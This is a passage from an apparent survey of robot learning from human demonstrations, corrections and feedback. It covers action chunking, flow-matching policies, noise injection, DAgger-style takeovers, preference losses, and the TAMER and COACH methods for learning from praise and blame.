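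All these experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunks, although they improved a lot when the researchers treated groups of five actions as one. People adjust movements guided by eye only about 2 to 10 times a second, so neighbouring actions in a fast recording belong to the same small movement. Chunks are probably still the safer choice for a robot like the shirt-folding one, which receives 50 actions a second.

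A robot executing a chunk can't respond to a slipping object until the chunk ends. A longer memory may remove the need for this trade-off. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations of the table-leg task, Zeng and colleagues reached 93.2% success with a memory of 12 to 20 images and chunks shorter than four steps. The best policy with a two-image memory used six-step chunks and reached 90.6%. On two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, extending the memory from two images to eight raised success and shortened the best chunk from eight steps to two.

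That approach needs a lot of data, because a policy with a long memory can learn to rely on misleading cues in it. Training the policy to predict long chunks of actions can help, even if the robot carries out only a small part of each chunk. *BPP* (2026) reports that policies with access to past images did significantly better when they trained on chunks of 50 actions and carried out 10 than when they trained on chunks of 10.

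### Generating actions from noise

In cases like the cup example, another remedy is to let the policy represent several possible actions instead of averaging them. Diffusion and flow-matching policies do this by starting from random numbers and turning them into an action in several passes through the network.

In flow matching, each training example combines a trainer's action a with random noise z. The program picks a number t between 0 and 1 and forms the mixture I = ta + (1 − t)z. The network receives the mixture, t and the observation, and learns to output the direction from noise to action, a − z, by minimizing

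‖b(I, t, o) − (a − z)‖²

To act, the robot's software draws new noise and moves it along the predicted direction in small steps (nine in Pan and colleagues' experiments). Different noise can lead to different actions, so the robot could go left around the cup after one draw and right after another. Diffusion policies use a related procedure, in which the network learns to remove noise from an action.

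Across 28 benchmarks, Pan and colleagues found little evidence that this ability explains the success of flow and diffusion policies, although many researchers believe it does. Earlier comparisons had often given these policies better networks than the regression policies they were compared with. When both types used the same networks, they performed about equally on most tasks. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, most of which required high precision.

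Even there, the policies didn't seem to be choosing between distinct options. On Tool Hang, flow matching succeeded 80% of the time with ordinary random draws and 76% when each action was the average of 64 draws. If the draws had split between distinct options, such as passing left or right of an obstacle, the average should have failed badly. Pan and colleagues then replaced the human demonstrations with ones from a policy that always acts the same way. Flow matching still did better, by 72% to 64%, but its lead was smaller than with the human data, where it was 78% to 58%. So variation among demonstrations may account for part of the advantage, but not all of it.

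Most of the benefit of flow matching seems to come from making a rough guess and then correcting it. Pan and colleagues built a policy with only two passes. The first pass predicts an action directly from the observation. The second, trained on trainers' actions with added noise, takes 0.9 times that guess and predicts the action again. This policy doesn't learn a range of possible actions, yet it roughly matched flow matching across the benchmarks. Removing either the noise or the second pass eliminated the advantage.

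The more successful policies didn't predict the trainers' actions any better on held-out demonstrations, but Pan and colleagues found that these policies' outputs stayed closer to plausible actions when the observations were unfamiliar. That matters for compounding error, since an implausible action in an unfamiliar state carries the robot further from familiar states. The finding also fits the theory of Simchowitz and colleagues, in which these more complex policies can avoid the worst case even when the trainer has only one way of doing the task. In their simulation, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than a regression policy, and adding chunks reduced the error further.

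Representing several possible actions may still matter. Pan and colleagues point out that the benchmarks contain few demonstrations relative to the number of possible observations, so conflicting actions seldom occur in nearly the same situation. Such conflicts could be much more common in a very large collection of demonstrations from many trainers.

### Adding noise while the trainer demonstrates

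A better policy can't make up for training data that lacks information about how to recover from errors. Pomerleau supplied this information for the self-driving van by shifting road images, but this method is harder to use for an arm holding cloth because software would have to predict how the cloth moves. Noise injection instead disturbs the robot during the demonstration so that the trainer shows it how to recover.

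While an operator steers a gripper towards a sleeve, the software can add a small random push to each command before sending it to the robot, but record the command without the push. When the gripper drifts off course, the operator steers it back, so the recording includes a recovery. If the software recorded the disturbed commands instead, the policy would learn to copy the pushes.

The noise doesn't have to push the robot into every possible deviation. Noise and the policy's mistakes both act through the robot's actions, so they tend to move it in the same directions. Where the system amplifies errors most, it also amplifies the noise most, so the demonstrations include the most examples of those deviations. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove a bound for smooth systems in which the trainer can recover, even if the system would be unstable without the trainer. When half the demonstrations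 are noisy and half are clean, the error over an attempt of T steps is at most on the order of (T/σ²) times the error on the demonstrations, where σ is the size of the noise, so it grows at most linearly with T instead of exponentially. More noise improves the bound, up to a limit set by the curvature of the system's dynamics and the trainer's policy.

The clean demonstrations matter because noisy ones follow a slightly different path on average, so a policy trained only on noisy demonstrations can retain an error that no amount of extra data will remove.

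Zhang and colleagues tested noise injection on simulated running robots. Disturbances averaging about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1 improved the policy when the recorded commands left out the noise and ruined it when they included it. With enough noisy demonstrations, the share without noise made little difference. The results were about as good as those of DAgger and DART, an earlier method that adjusts its noise to the learner's mistakes, although the trainer never had to respond to the learner's own attempts. Noise also helped on Tool Hang with only 50 demonstrations.

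In these tests the trainer was a computer policy that responded to every disturbance immediately. Human operators need time to react. If they adjust only 2 to 10 times a second, pushes that change direction 50 times a second will mostly feel like shaking. Slower pushes, each lasting a few tenths of a second, would probably give clearer recoveries but make the operator's work slower and more tiring. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous tasks, and an operator could reasonably object to it when threading a needle or pouring hot coffee.

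Small pushes also produce mostly small recoveries. The policy can learn from them how to bring a gripper back to a sleeve, but it is unlikely to learn what to do after picking up two shirts at once.

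## Correcting the robot while it acts

A trainer can't demonstrate a recovery from every possible mistake, but a learner makes only some of them. When the learner attempts the task, the trainer can see which mistakes it makes and then supply the right actions for those situations.

### Labelling the states the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and it works in rounds:

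1. The trainer demonstrates the task, and behaviour cloning turns the demonstrations into a first policy.
2. The policy attempts the task while software records every state it reaches.
3. For each of these states, the trainer gives the action that he or she would have taken there.
4. The software adds the labelled states to the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the team keeps the policy that does best in validation.

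The trainer can also choose some of the actions during early rounds, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the data with states a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that giving the learner full control after the first round often worked best. DAgger beat earlier methods on both a racing game, where a person supplied the steering, and Super Mario Bros., where a planning program was the trainer.

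Its guarantee depends on recoverability. Suppose that the learner's action differs from the trainer's with probability ε in the states the learner itself reaches, and that one wrong action costs at most μ if the trainer takes over afterwards. Now imagine attempts in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the trainer finishes the task. At t = 0 the trainer does everything, and at t = H the learner does. Raising t by one gives the learner a single extra step. With probability ε this changes the action, and the change costs at most μ. Adding up all H steps gives

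J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ μεH

In the earlier example, a learner with a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps lost about 5 steps of reward because it couldn't recover. If its error rate is 0.1% in the states it reaches itself, and each mistake loses the reward for one step, the expected loss falls to 1 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 steps. If a mistake takes 20 steps to correct, the expected loss is at most 2 steps. A mistake that nobody can undo, such as tearing the shirt, may lose the reward for all 100 steps, which raises the bound to 10 steps, no better than the worst case for behaviour cloning.

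An error rate of 0.1% is harder to reach here, because the learner's own states are more varied than the trainer's. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's error comes close to that of the best single policy for all the collected states. However, their result requires unlimited attempts in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of steps in the task, while robot teams usually manage two to four rounds. Foster and colleagues proved that querying the trainer during practice does not always help, so only experiments can show whether it helps on robots.

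### Letting the trainer take over

Step 3 is easy for a planning program, which can compute a good move for any frame of a video game, but much harder for a person, because people steer by feedback. A driver turns the wheel a little, sees how far the car swings, and adjusts. When the driver is only labelling, the car doesn't respond to the wheel, so a driver who turns too far can't tell and may keep turning further. With a robot arm, the trainer would have to move a leader arm along the right path while the follower arm went somewhere else.

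Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) avoids this by giving the operator full control. The operator watches while the policy runs. When the attempt starts to go wrong, the operator takes over, steers the robot back to a good state and returns control to the policy. Only the steps under the operator's control go into the training data. *DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a clothes-folding robot because the operator doesn't have to label continuously while control is mixed between human and policy. It also suggests using how often the operator takes over to judge whether another round is worthwhile.

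The guarantee no longer strictly applies, because the operator labels only states that look bad enough to act on. A small error that seems harmless gets no label, even if it causes a failure ten seconds later. After a takeover, the operator's actions also determine which states come next, so the data shift back towards the operator's habits.

Even so, takeovers can help a lot. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, compared them with extra demonstrations on two simulated and six real tasks. The starting policies succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. Adding 100 demonstrations per task raised this to 58.3%, while 100 attempts with corrections, collected over four rounds, raised it to 93.9%. In one task, a mobile two-armed robot boxes up books, which takes nearly two minutes. It succeeded in 3 of 25 trials with the starting policy, 13 after the extra demonstrations, and 23 after the corrections.

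This comparison matches the number of attempts but not the hours of work. Ai and colleagues measured how long operators were in control, not how long they watched. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, estimate that 100 attempts take 2.0 worker-hours as demonstrations and 3.9 with corrections, counting resets and watching. At those rates, the time needed for 100 attempts with corrections would be enough for about 195 demonstrations. To match corrections, the extra 95 demonstrations would have to add about 36 percentage points after the first 100 had added 33, which seems unlikely because returns usually diminish. The comparison would favour corrections more if one person could watch several robots.

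Retraining between rounds also helped, though less clearly. Ai and colleagues compared four rounds of 25 attempts with a single batch of 100 attempts by the original policy. On a simulated strawberry-moving task, success was 92.8% with four rounds and 89.2% with one batch. On a simulated task with a fridge, the rates were 90.0% and 80.0%, but the single-batch result varied widely between evaluation runs.

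Averaged over the eight tasks, the time operators spent controlling the robot per attempt fell by 72% between the first and fourth rounds of training. To see whether this held for different people, Ai and colleagues had three operators with varied experience teach a robot arm to hang a mug on a rack. Each supervised 25 attempts in each of three rounds. The cumulative share of time under human control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third.

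These are running totals, so they understate the change. If all rounds lasted equally long, the three operators were in control for about 10%, 13% and 14% of the last two rounds. The operator who at first was in control twice as much as the others ended up close to them. The shares would also fall if the operators simply became more patient, because they decide when to step in. But the policy probably did improve, since corrections in the main experiment raised unaided success at mug hanging from 24% to 92%.

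### When to step in and how to hand over

A team that uses takeovers must decide when the operator should step in, where the correction should start, how to hand control to the operator, which data to keep, and how heavily to weight it. Three systems from 2026 make these choices differently.

In *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a mobile two-armed robot first learns from recordings of people using handheld grippers. The recordings don't include forces. To press a cardboard flap shut, the robot needs a target position beyond the cardboard's surface, and the recorded path doesn't include one. The researchers therefore added corrections for two tasks with a lot of contact, folding a box and hanging up a jacket. In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an arm with a five-fingered hand to pull out a tissue and pick up a plush toy. Zhu and colleagues trained two arms, each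 with a 20-joint hand, on five tasks with a marker pen.

| | Pixel-UMI | DexHiL | 20-joint hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of correction | Where the policy errs | Just before a likely failure | Up to 5 seconds before the takeover, after a rewind |
| Handover | Operator's movement added to the arm's current position | Operator's movement added to the arm's position at takeover | Operator matches the hand's pose, then a 2-second blend |
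| Data kept | Whole successful attempts | From the last takeover to the end | The operator's completion of the task |
| Weighting | All data equal | Half the weight on corrections | Half of each batch from the newest corrections |
| Result | Task progress from 7% to 80% in two rounds | Success from 10% to 95% (tissue) and 0% to 65% (toy) in three rounds | Success from 10% to 70% in two rounds on passing the pen between hands |

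These results can't be used to rank the three systems because they come from different robots and tasks. Pixel-UMI's figure also includes partial credit for unfinished attempts. Experiments that change one choice at a time are more informative.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the timing of takeovers. Operators wore a headset that drew the next 1.5 seconds of the gripper's planned path in the real workspace, so they could step in before an error instead of during or after it. The researchers used behaviour cloning to train policies on five correction episodes, which were all late, all early, or a mixture of two early and three late. They ran each policy 25 times on each of four tasks. Average success was 37% with late takeovers and 40% with early ones, which is no real difference. The mixture averaged 52% and did best on every task.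 This makes sense if the policy needs to learn both to avoid errors and to recover from them.

A policy trained on late takeovers may learn to make recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong. In successful attempts, policies trained on late corrections made these unnecessary movements about ten times as often as those trained on early ones.

Rewinding lets an operator see an error and then correct the robot from a point before it happened. In the system that Zhu and colleagues built, software stores the last five seconds of the robot's movement, and the operator picks a moment to return to. But the software can only move the robot back, not the objects. If a pen has slipped between the fingers, returning the fingers to their old positions won't put it back, so the researchers couldn't use corrections for rotating the pen in the hand. Rewinding also removes the mistake from the example,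 so the policy trains on fewer recoveries.

Software can also choose when the person should correct the policy. In *HIL-UMI* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a person does the task with a handheld gripper while the current policy predicts what it would do from the same camera images. The software samples ten predictions and scores them by their average distance from the person's movement, minus half their average distance from each other. A high score means the predictions differ from the person's movement by more than the policy's uncertainty explains, and the person then records a new demonstration from that point.

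Collecting the data doesn't require running a robot, so on a table-clearing task each recorded frame took 73 milliseconds, compared with 413 for HG-DAgger. The resulting policy scored about five points higher out of 100, but each policy had ten attempts and the training methods also differed, so the score is weak evidence that the data was better. The method also lacks DAgger's main advantage, which is recording where the policy's own actions lead. Because a person holds the gripper throughout, the software detects where the policy would depart from the person's path but doesn't record where the policy would end up.

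The handover itself can spoil data. If the robot's hand is half closed and the operator's is open, switching control makes the fingers jump, and the first second of the "correction" shows the operator's hand and the robot's coming into line. Pixel-UMI and DexHiL avoid this for the arm by using only the operator's change in position. Ai and colleagues use motorized leader arms that follow the policy's commands, so they are already in the right place when the operator touches them. Zhu and colleagues need the operator's actual finger positions, so they show both poses on a screen until the operator has matched them, then shift the command gradually:

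command = (1 − α) × last command before the takeover + α × operator's command

Here α rises from 0 to 1 over two seconds. The software records the operator's command instead of the blended one, just as noise injection records commands without the noise.

### Which data to keep and how to weight them

An attempt with a takeover includes stretches where the policy was in control. Training on these stretches can teach the policy to repeat the approach that led to the error. On Ai and colleagues' strawberry task, training on everything gave 10.8% success, far below the starting policy's 53.2%, while training only on demonstrations and corrections gave 92.8%. On the fridge task, the choice of data made little difference (88.0% against 90.0%), perhaps because that policy was a large pretrained model and the strawberry policy was not.

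Liu and colleagues found the opposite. After two rounds, keeping whole attempts gave 79.8% task progress, compared with 69.8% for keeping only the operator's segments. Their original demonstrations came from handheld grippers, so the stretches under the policy's control added useful images from the real robot, paired with the commands it had received. They also kept only attempts that ended in success. A team whose demonstrations already come from the robot has less to gain from keeping such stretches and should probably start by leaving them out.

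DexHiL discards everything before the last takeover. Han and colleagues argue that attempts with several takeovers contain incoherent movements, and that the policy's actions before a takeover are poor examples anyway. This leaves very short segments, about 3 seconds each compared with 10 for a demonstration, which a large set of demonstrations could easily swamp. They therefore multiply each example's training loss by

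w = desired share of its category / actual share of its category

and set the desired share of corrections to one half. If corrections make up 10% of the data, each one counts five times as much as it otherwise would, and each demonstration a little over half as much.

With this weighting, the policy pulled out a tissue in 19 of 20 attempts and picked up the toy in 13 of 20. Without it, the policy succeeded 16 and 4 times. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 17% of the time for the tissue and about 0.5% of the time for the toy. Unweighted corrections weren't clearly better than the same number of extra demonstrations, which led to 15 successes with the tissue and 7 with the toy.

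Han and colleagues also report 35% less human labour than with demonstrations alone, 13 minutes instead of 20. The 13 minutes matches the recorded time alone (60 demonstrations of 10 seconds and 60 corrections of 3 seconds). It leaves out the time spent watching and resetting, which accounts for much of the labour in Zhu and colleagues' estimate.

Giving corrections half the weight doesn't always help. Ai and colleagues tried SIRIUS, an earlier method that also draws half its training examples from corrections but may include the policy's own actions. It reached 71.6% on the fridge task and 78.8% on the strawberries, well below HG-DAgger, which used no special weighting. The best weight probably depends on the amount of correction data. The DexHiL policy trained on ten short corrections per task in each round, while Ai and colleagues had 25 much longer attempts.

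### Copying a correction or using it as a hint

When an operator nudges a gripper to the left to save a badly placed tray, the nudge shows that the robot needed help and roughly which way to move. But the nudge may be too large, too late or aimed at the wrong spot. Amin and colleagues, for instance, don't regard corrections as optimal supervision. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot does better if it uses corrections only to guide its own search.

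They left the original policy unchanged and trained a small add-on that adjusts its actions. For each of three tasks, an operator supervised 8 to 10 attempts and nudged the arm with a handheld controller when necessary. One version of the add-on learned to reproduce the nudges. The other took only two kinds of information from them:

- **When to adjust.** The add-on learned to recognise the five time steps before a nudge began. A detector trained on the nudges themselves never switched on in ten unaided attempts, because by then the operator had already changed the situation. The one trained on the preceding steps switched on in all ten.
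- **Which movements to try.** The arm has seven joints, but two or three combinations of joint movements accounted for at least 96% of the nudges' squared size. The add-on could adjust the arm only in these combinations.

The robot then practised by itself, and reinforcement learning selected the adjustments that led to success.

| Successes out of 12 | Stacking trays | Inserting a marker | Stacking cups |
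|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Add-on that copies corrections | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Add-on that learns from a task reward | 12 | 7 | 8 |

The reward-based add-on clearly did better than the copying one, but not only because it learned from a reward. It also had two rounds of practice that the copying one didn't, and it searched a much smaller range of movements. Singh and colleagues did train a copying add-on with the same restricted range, but they compared only its outputs, not how often it succeeded. Its typical adjustments were nearly four times as large as those of the reward-based one. It had also learned very little about the corrections, reducing the error in predicting new ones by only 4%. With so few examples, this could be a failure to learn the corrections as much as a fault in the corrections themselves.

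Ai and colleagues' results support this. They also tried an add-on that copied corrections, and it succeeded less often than the original policy on both simulated tasks, with 19.6% against 39.6% on the fridge task and 46.8% against 53.2% on the strawberry task. Retraining the whole policy on corrections succeeded at least 90% of the time on both. So copying can work well, at least with about 100 corrected attempts and a policy that can be retrained in full. With only ten attempts and a fixed policy, it is safer to treat corrections as hints, provided the team can define a reward and let the robot practise.

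### Reading corrections as preferences

A correction also contains a comparison. By taking over, the operator rejects what the robot was about to do in favour of something else. To use this, Jiang and colleagues keep the policy running during a takeover without carrying out its plans. Each rejected plan, A⁻, forms a pair with the actions that the robot actually carried out from the same moment, A⁺. If ℓ(A) is the policy's usual training loss on a sequence of actions, the additional loss for each pair is

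−log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The loss is about 0.69 when the policy reproduces both sequences equally well, and it falls as the policy comes to favour the correction. Copying only tells the policy what to do, while this loss also identifies a specific plan to avoid. Training continues on the original demonstrations at the same time.

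Across all tasks and amounts of data, a policy trained this way on early takeovers succeeded 70.3% of the time, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger with late takeovers. With a pretrained vision-language-action model, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%. To separate the effects of timing and training method, Jiang and colleagues tested every combination of the two, using the smallest number of demonstrations.

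| Success rate (%) | Picking up a banana | Folding a towel | Cooking a carrot | Putting a lemon in a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, late takeovers | 56 | 48 | 24 | 20 |
| Copying, early takeovers | 56 | 40 | 28 | 36 |
| Copying, both | 60 | 52 | 36 | 60 |
| Preferences, late takeovers | 48 | 36 | 24 | 16 |
| Preferences, early takeovers | 56 | 68 | 52 | 40 |
| Preferences, both | 16 | 20 | 0 | 12 |

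Preference learning helped only when operators took over early. With late takeovers, it did no better than copying on any task, perhaps because the preferred actions then begin by undoing an error, so the policy learns to favour undoing errors over continuing the task. Mixing early and late takeovers made preference learning collapse, although the same mixture was the best data for copying. Copying the mixture averaged 52%, close to the 54% for preference learning with early takeovers. A team whose operators can't reliably step in early would do better to use copying, which also doesn't require the headset.

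The moment when a person takes over may also be informative. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They used the corrections to learn a value function, a score for how good each situation seemed to the person watching. For one set of comparisons, they assumed that the corrected path was better than the path the robot had planned. For another, they assumed that each moment leading up to the correction was worse than the one before.

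Comparisons between the corrected and planned paths were best for working out where the person wanted the object to go. Comparisons from before the takeover were best for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about one second. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't train a robot with these scores, so it is still unclear whether they would reduce takeovers. The scores also rest on the assumption that people step in because the robot is doing worse, and an operator who was distracted for three seconds would make a good stretch of movement look like a decline.

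## Training by praise, blame and preference

A trainer who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to judge how well a robot does it, and the robot can learn from these judgements instead of a coded reward. But the robot's software has to infer which behaviour each judgement refers to and what the trainer meant by it.

### Predicting what will please the trainer

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, learns to predict the trainer's feedback. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The software compares this feedback, h, with its prediction Ĥ(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and adjusts its model to reduce the difference. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction:

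a = arg max Ĥ(s, a)

If the trainer keeps disapproving of the action with the highest predicted score, that score falls until another action overtakes it, so the agent tries new actions without choosing them at random. Silence leaves the scores unchanged, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention. The agent can keep using the model that predicts these scores after the trainer leaves.

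Knox and Stone first tested this on Tetris. The agent chose where to place each falling piece, and the model's inputs were the changes each placement would make to the board, including changes in the column heights and the number of holes (empty squares with a block above them). Suppose all the model's weights are zero, a placement creates one hole and the trainer responds with −1. The prediction is 0, so the error is −1, and the weight on holes changes by −α, where α is the step size. The model now predicts less approval for creating a hole on any board, including boards the trainer has never seen.

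Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained agents. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Of the earlier programs, which learned from the game score, the fastest needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. The others made no progress in their first 100 games or more, but after 1,500 to 5,000 games they cleared between about 3,000 and 590,000 lines. The agents trained with human feedback therefore improved much faster at first but peaked much lower. Knox and Stone suspect that the simple model and its small, incremental updates limited the peak. Most trainers also stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent more.

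Each Tetris placement took more than a second, which gave the trainer time to judge it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, extended the method to a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. It acts about every 0.15 seconds, so it has moved on before the trainer can press a key. The software therefore divides the feedback among recent actions. Each action's share is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

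c = ∫ f(x) dx

Here f is an assumed distribution of the trainer's delay, and the integral covers the time the action took, measured backwards from the key press. For the car, f was uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. An action that lasted from 0.40 to 0.25 seconds before the press gets 0.15/0.4 = 37.5% of the credit. One that began 0.15 seconds before the press gets none, because the trainer is assumed to need at least 0.2 seconds to react.

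The right delay to assume between an action and its feedback depends on what people wait to see. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a deep neural network to predict feedback from the screen images of an Atari bowling game. The nine trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Spreading credit evenly over delays of up to about four seconds worked better than a distribution that favoured short delays.

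Each trainer taught for 15 minutes and typically gave about 1,000 feedback signals. Six of the nine agents ended up bowling better than their trainers. This supports the idea that judging a task can be easier than doing it, although each trainer's own score came from only two games.

### How praise can make a robot go in circles

TAMER chooses each action using only the feedback predicted for that action. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, and all rewards count equally when γ = 1.

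Suppose a trainer wants a robot to leave a room with a table in it. The door is three steps away. The trainer gives +1 for each of the first two steps towards the door and +10 for going through it, which ends the session. The robot could also circle the table, taking two steps towards the door along one side and two steps back along the other. The trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −1 for the first step back, but misses the second. Each lap therefore earns 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, and the robot can keep circling for ever.

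| Discount factor γ | Total for leaving | Total for circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 11.8 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 12 | Unlimited |

A robot with γ = 0.99 that maximizes this total never leaves. With γ = 1, no reward for leaving could be large enough, because the robot could always earn more by doing more laps. The trainer would have to make sure that no possible lap earned more praise than blame.

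Knox and Stone named this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). In a longer follow-up, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they used each of 19 models of human feedback from the car task as an ordinary reward function. With γ = 1, all 19 led to the worst possible performance. They watched five of the resulting agents, and all five were going round in circles.

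Those trainers had been teaching TAMER agents, so they might have given different feedback to an agent that planned ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment in which 42 people taught a simulated robot to cross a 30-square maze, with γ set to one of five values. Agents reached the goal less often as γ increased. In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer gave more praise than blame for at least one loop through the maze.

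TAMER avoids the problem by assuming that the trainer has already thought ahead. If a person praises a step because it leads to the door, the praise already reflects the value of reaching the door, so the agent doesn't need to add later praise to it. In the example, a TAMER agent would take each forward step and then go through the door, because each action has the highest expected feedback at that moment. Because the agent considers only immediate feedback, it can't work out a route from praise for reaching the goal, and the trainer has to teach the whole route. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) describe this as micromanagement in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*.

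### Planning ahead with human feedback

The 2014 paper also introduced VI-TAMER, which learns the same model of feedback but plans ahead with it. It repeatedly updates the value V of every state:

V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

The maximum is over actions, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. To prevent circling, Knox and Stone made the task continuous, so an agent that reached the goal went straight back to the start and kept collecting feedback. In the example, leaving would then earn 12 points every three steps. With γ = 0.99, the total for leaving would rise from 11.8 to about 397, compared with 25.6 for circling.

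With this change, agents that planned far ahead learned the maze about as well as shortsighted ones, and they seemed to have learned more about the goal itself. Of the 19 agents that trainers successfully taught with γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten tested squares off the usual path. When the researchers blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found another route. Only 1 of 14 did so with γ = 0.9, and none did with lower values.

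However, VI-TAMER had to know where every action leads, and it updated all 30 squares about 40 times per step. A robot that handles cloth has far too many possible states to update them all this way. When Knox and Stone tested a version that mostly updated states near the agent, the agent took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the full version. They suspect that because people give so much praise, familiar places come to look better to the agent than unexplored ones. They recommended shortsighted learning for practical uses at the time.

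### What people mean by praise and blame

People tend to praise more than they blame. Knox and Stone cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 69.8% of the feedback was positive. Even in the first quarter of training, when the agent usually performed worst, 16 of 18 trainers gave more praise than blame. In Knox and Stone's own data from Tetris and the car task, this was true of 45 of 46 trainers, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

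The balance of praise and blame also depends on how the learner responds. In the first maze experiment, most trainers whose agents had a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more blame than praise. One trainer whose agent had a γ of 0.9 reported that the robot hardly reacted to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

Trainers also tend to give less feedback over time. In the Tetris experiment, the amount of feedback per game rose until the third game and then fell sharply, although the games stayed about as long. The trainers may have grown tired, or they may have seen no reason to keep praising something the agent already did well.

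MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (labelled as a mild electric shock) and +50 (treats). In the first two rounds, the dog walked across the green squares, took a safe detour or followed the best path, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

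In that round, the trainers judged the same first step by whether it improved on what the dog had done before. Their average feedback was +9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the green squares, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour and −10.8 if it had been taking the best path. Fatigue can't explain this difference, since everyone had watched two rounds.

TAMER treats feedback as a fixed score for an action in a given state, so if the trainer's praise for a good action becomes weaker, the predicted score falls and the agent may abandon the action. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They first taught it with many quick rewards to stay still near a pink ball, then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove off, because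 one reward was much less than the model had predicted.

Their alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), interprets feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected total if it follows that policy from state s onward. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always picks the worst, V is about 1, so the middle action has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always picks the best, V is about 3 and the middle action's advantage is about −1. The best action's advantage shrinks from about +2 to about 0, which matches the way people's praise fades.

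COACH uses the feedback f to change the policy's parameters θ directly:

θ ← θ + αf∇log π(a | s)

Praise makes an action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence leaves its probability unchanged. Weak praise can't undo strong praise, because it still makes the action more likely. If people's feedback matches the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that situation, the method converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

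With COACH, the TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds and learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. To teach it to approach a cylinder, the trainer taught it to follow a ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and then rewarded the whole approach. TAMER learned only the three behaviours that didn't require combining earlier lessons. But one of the researchers did all the training and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports, so the comparison doesn't show how much an ordinary user would gain from COACH. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft.

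People may use praise to tell a learner that it acted correctly, rather than as a reward for it to maximize. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested this by checking whether trainers give praise in a way that lets a reward-maximizing learner keep collecting it by repeating a loop of actions. A trainer who means praise as an incentive should avoid such loops, or remove them once the learner exploits them, while one who means "that was right" has no reason to worry about them.

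In the first set of experiments, people judged separate actions by virtual dogs. In the second, they taught a dog whose programmed behaviour improved over time. In the third, they taught real learning algorithms, some of which maximized reward while others treated feedback as a message. Across all three, Ho and colleagues found that people were strongly biased towards using feedback as a message. People also seem to interpret punishment from others as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

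A learner that treats feedback as a message tries to infer which behaviour, π*, the trainer has in mind:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

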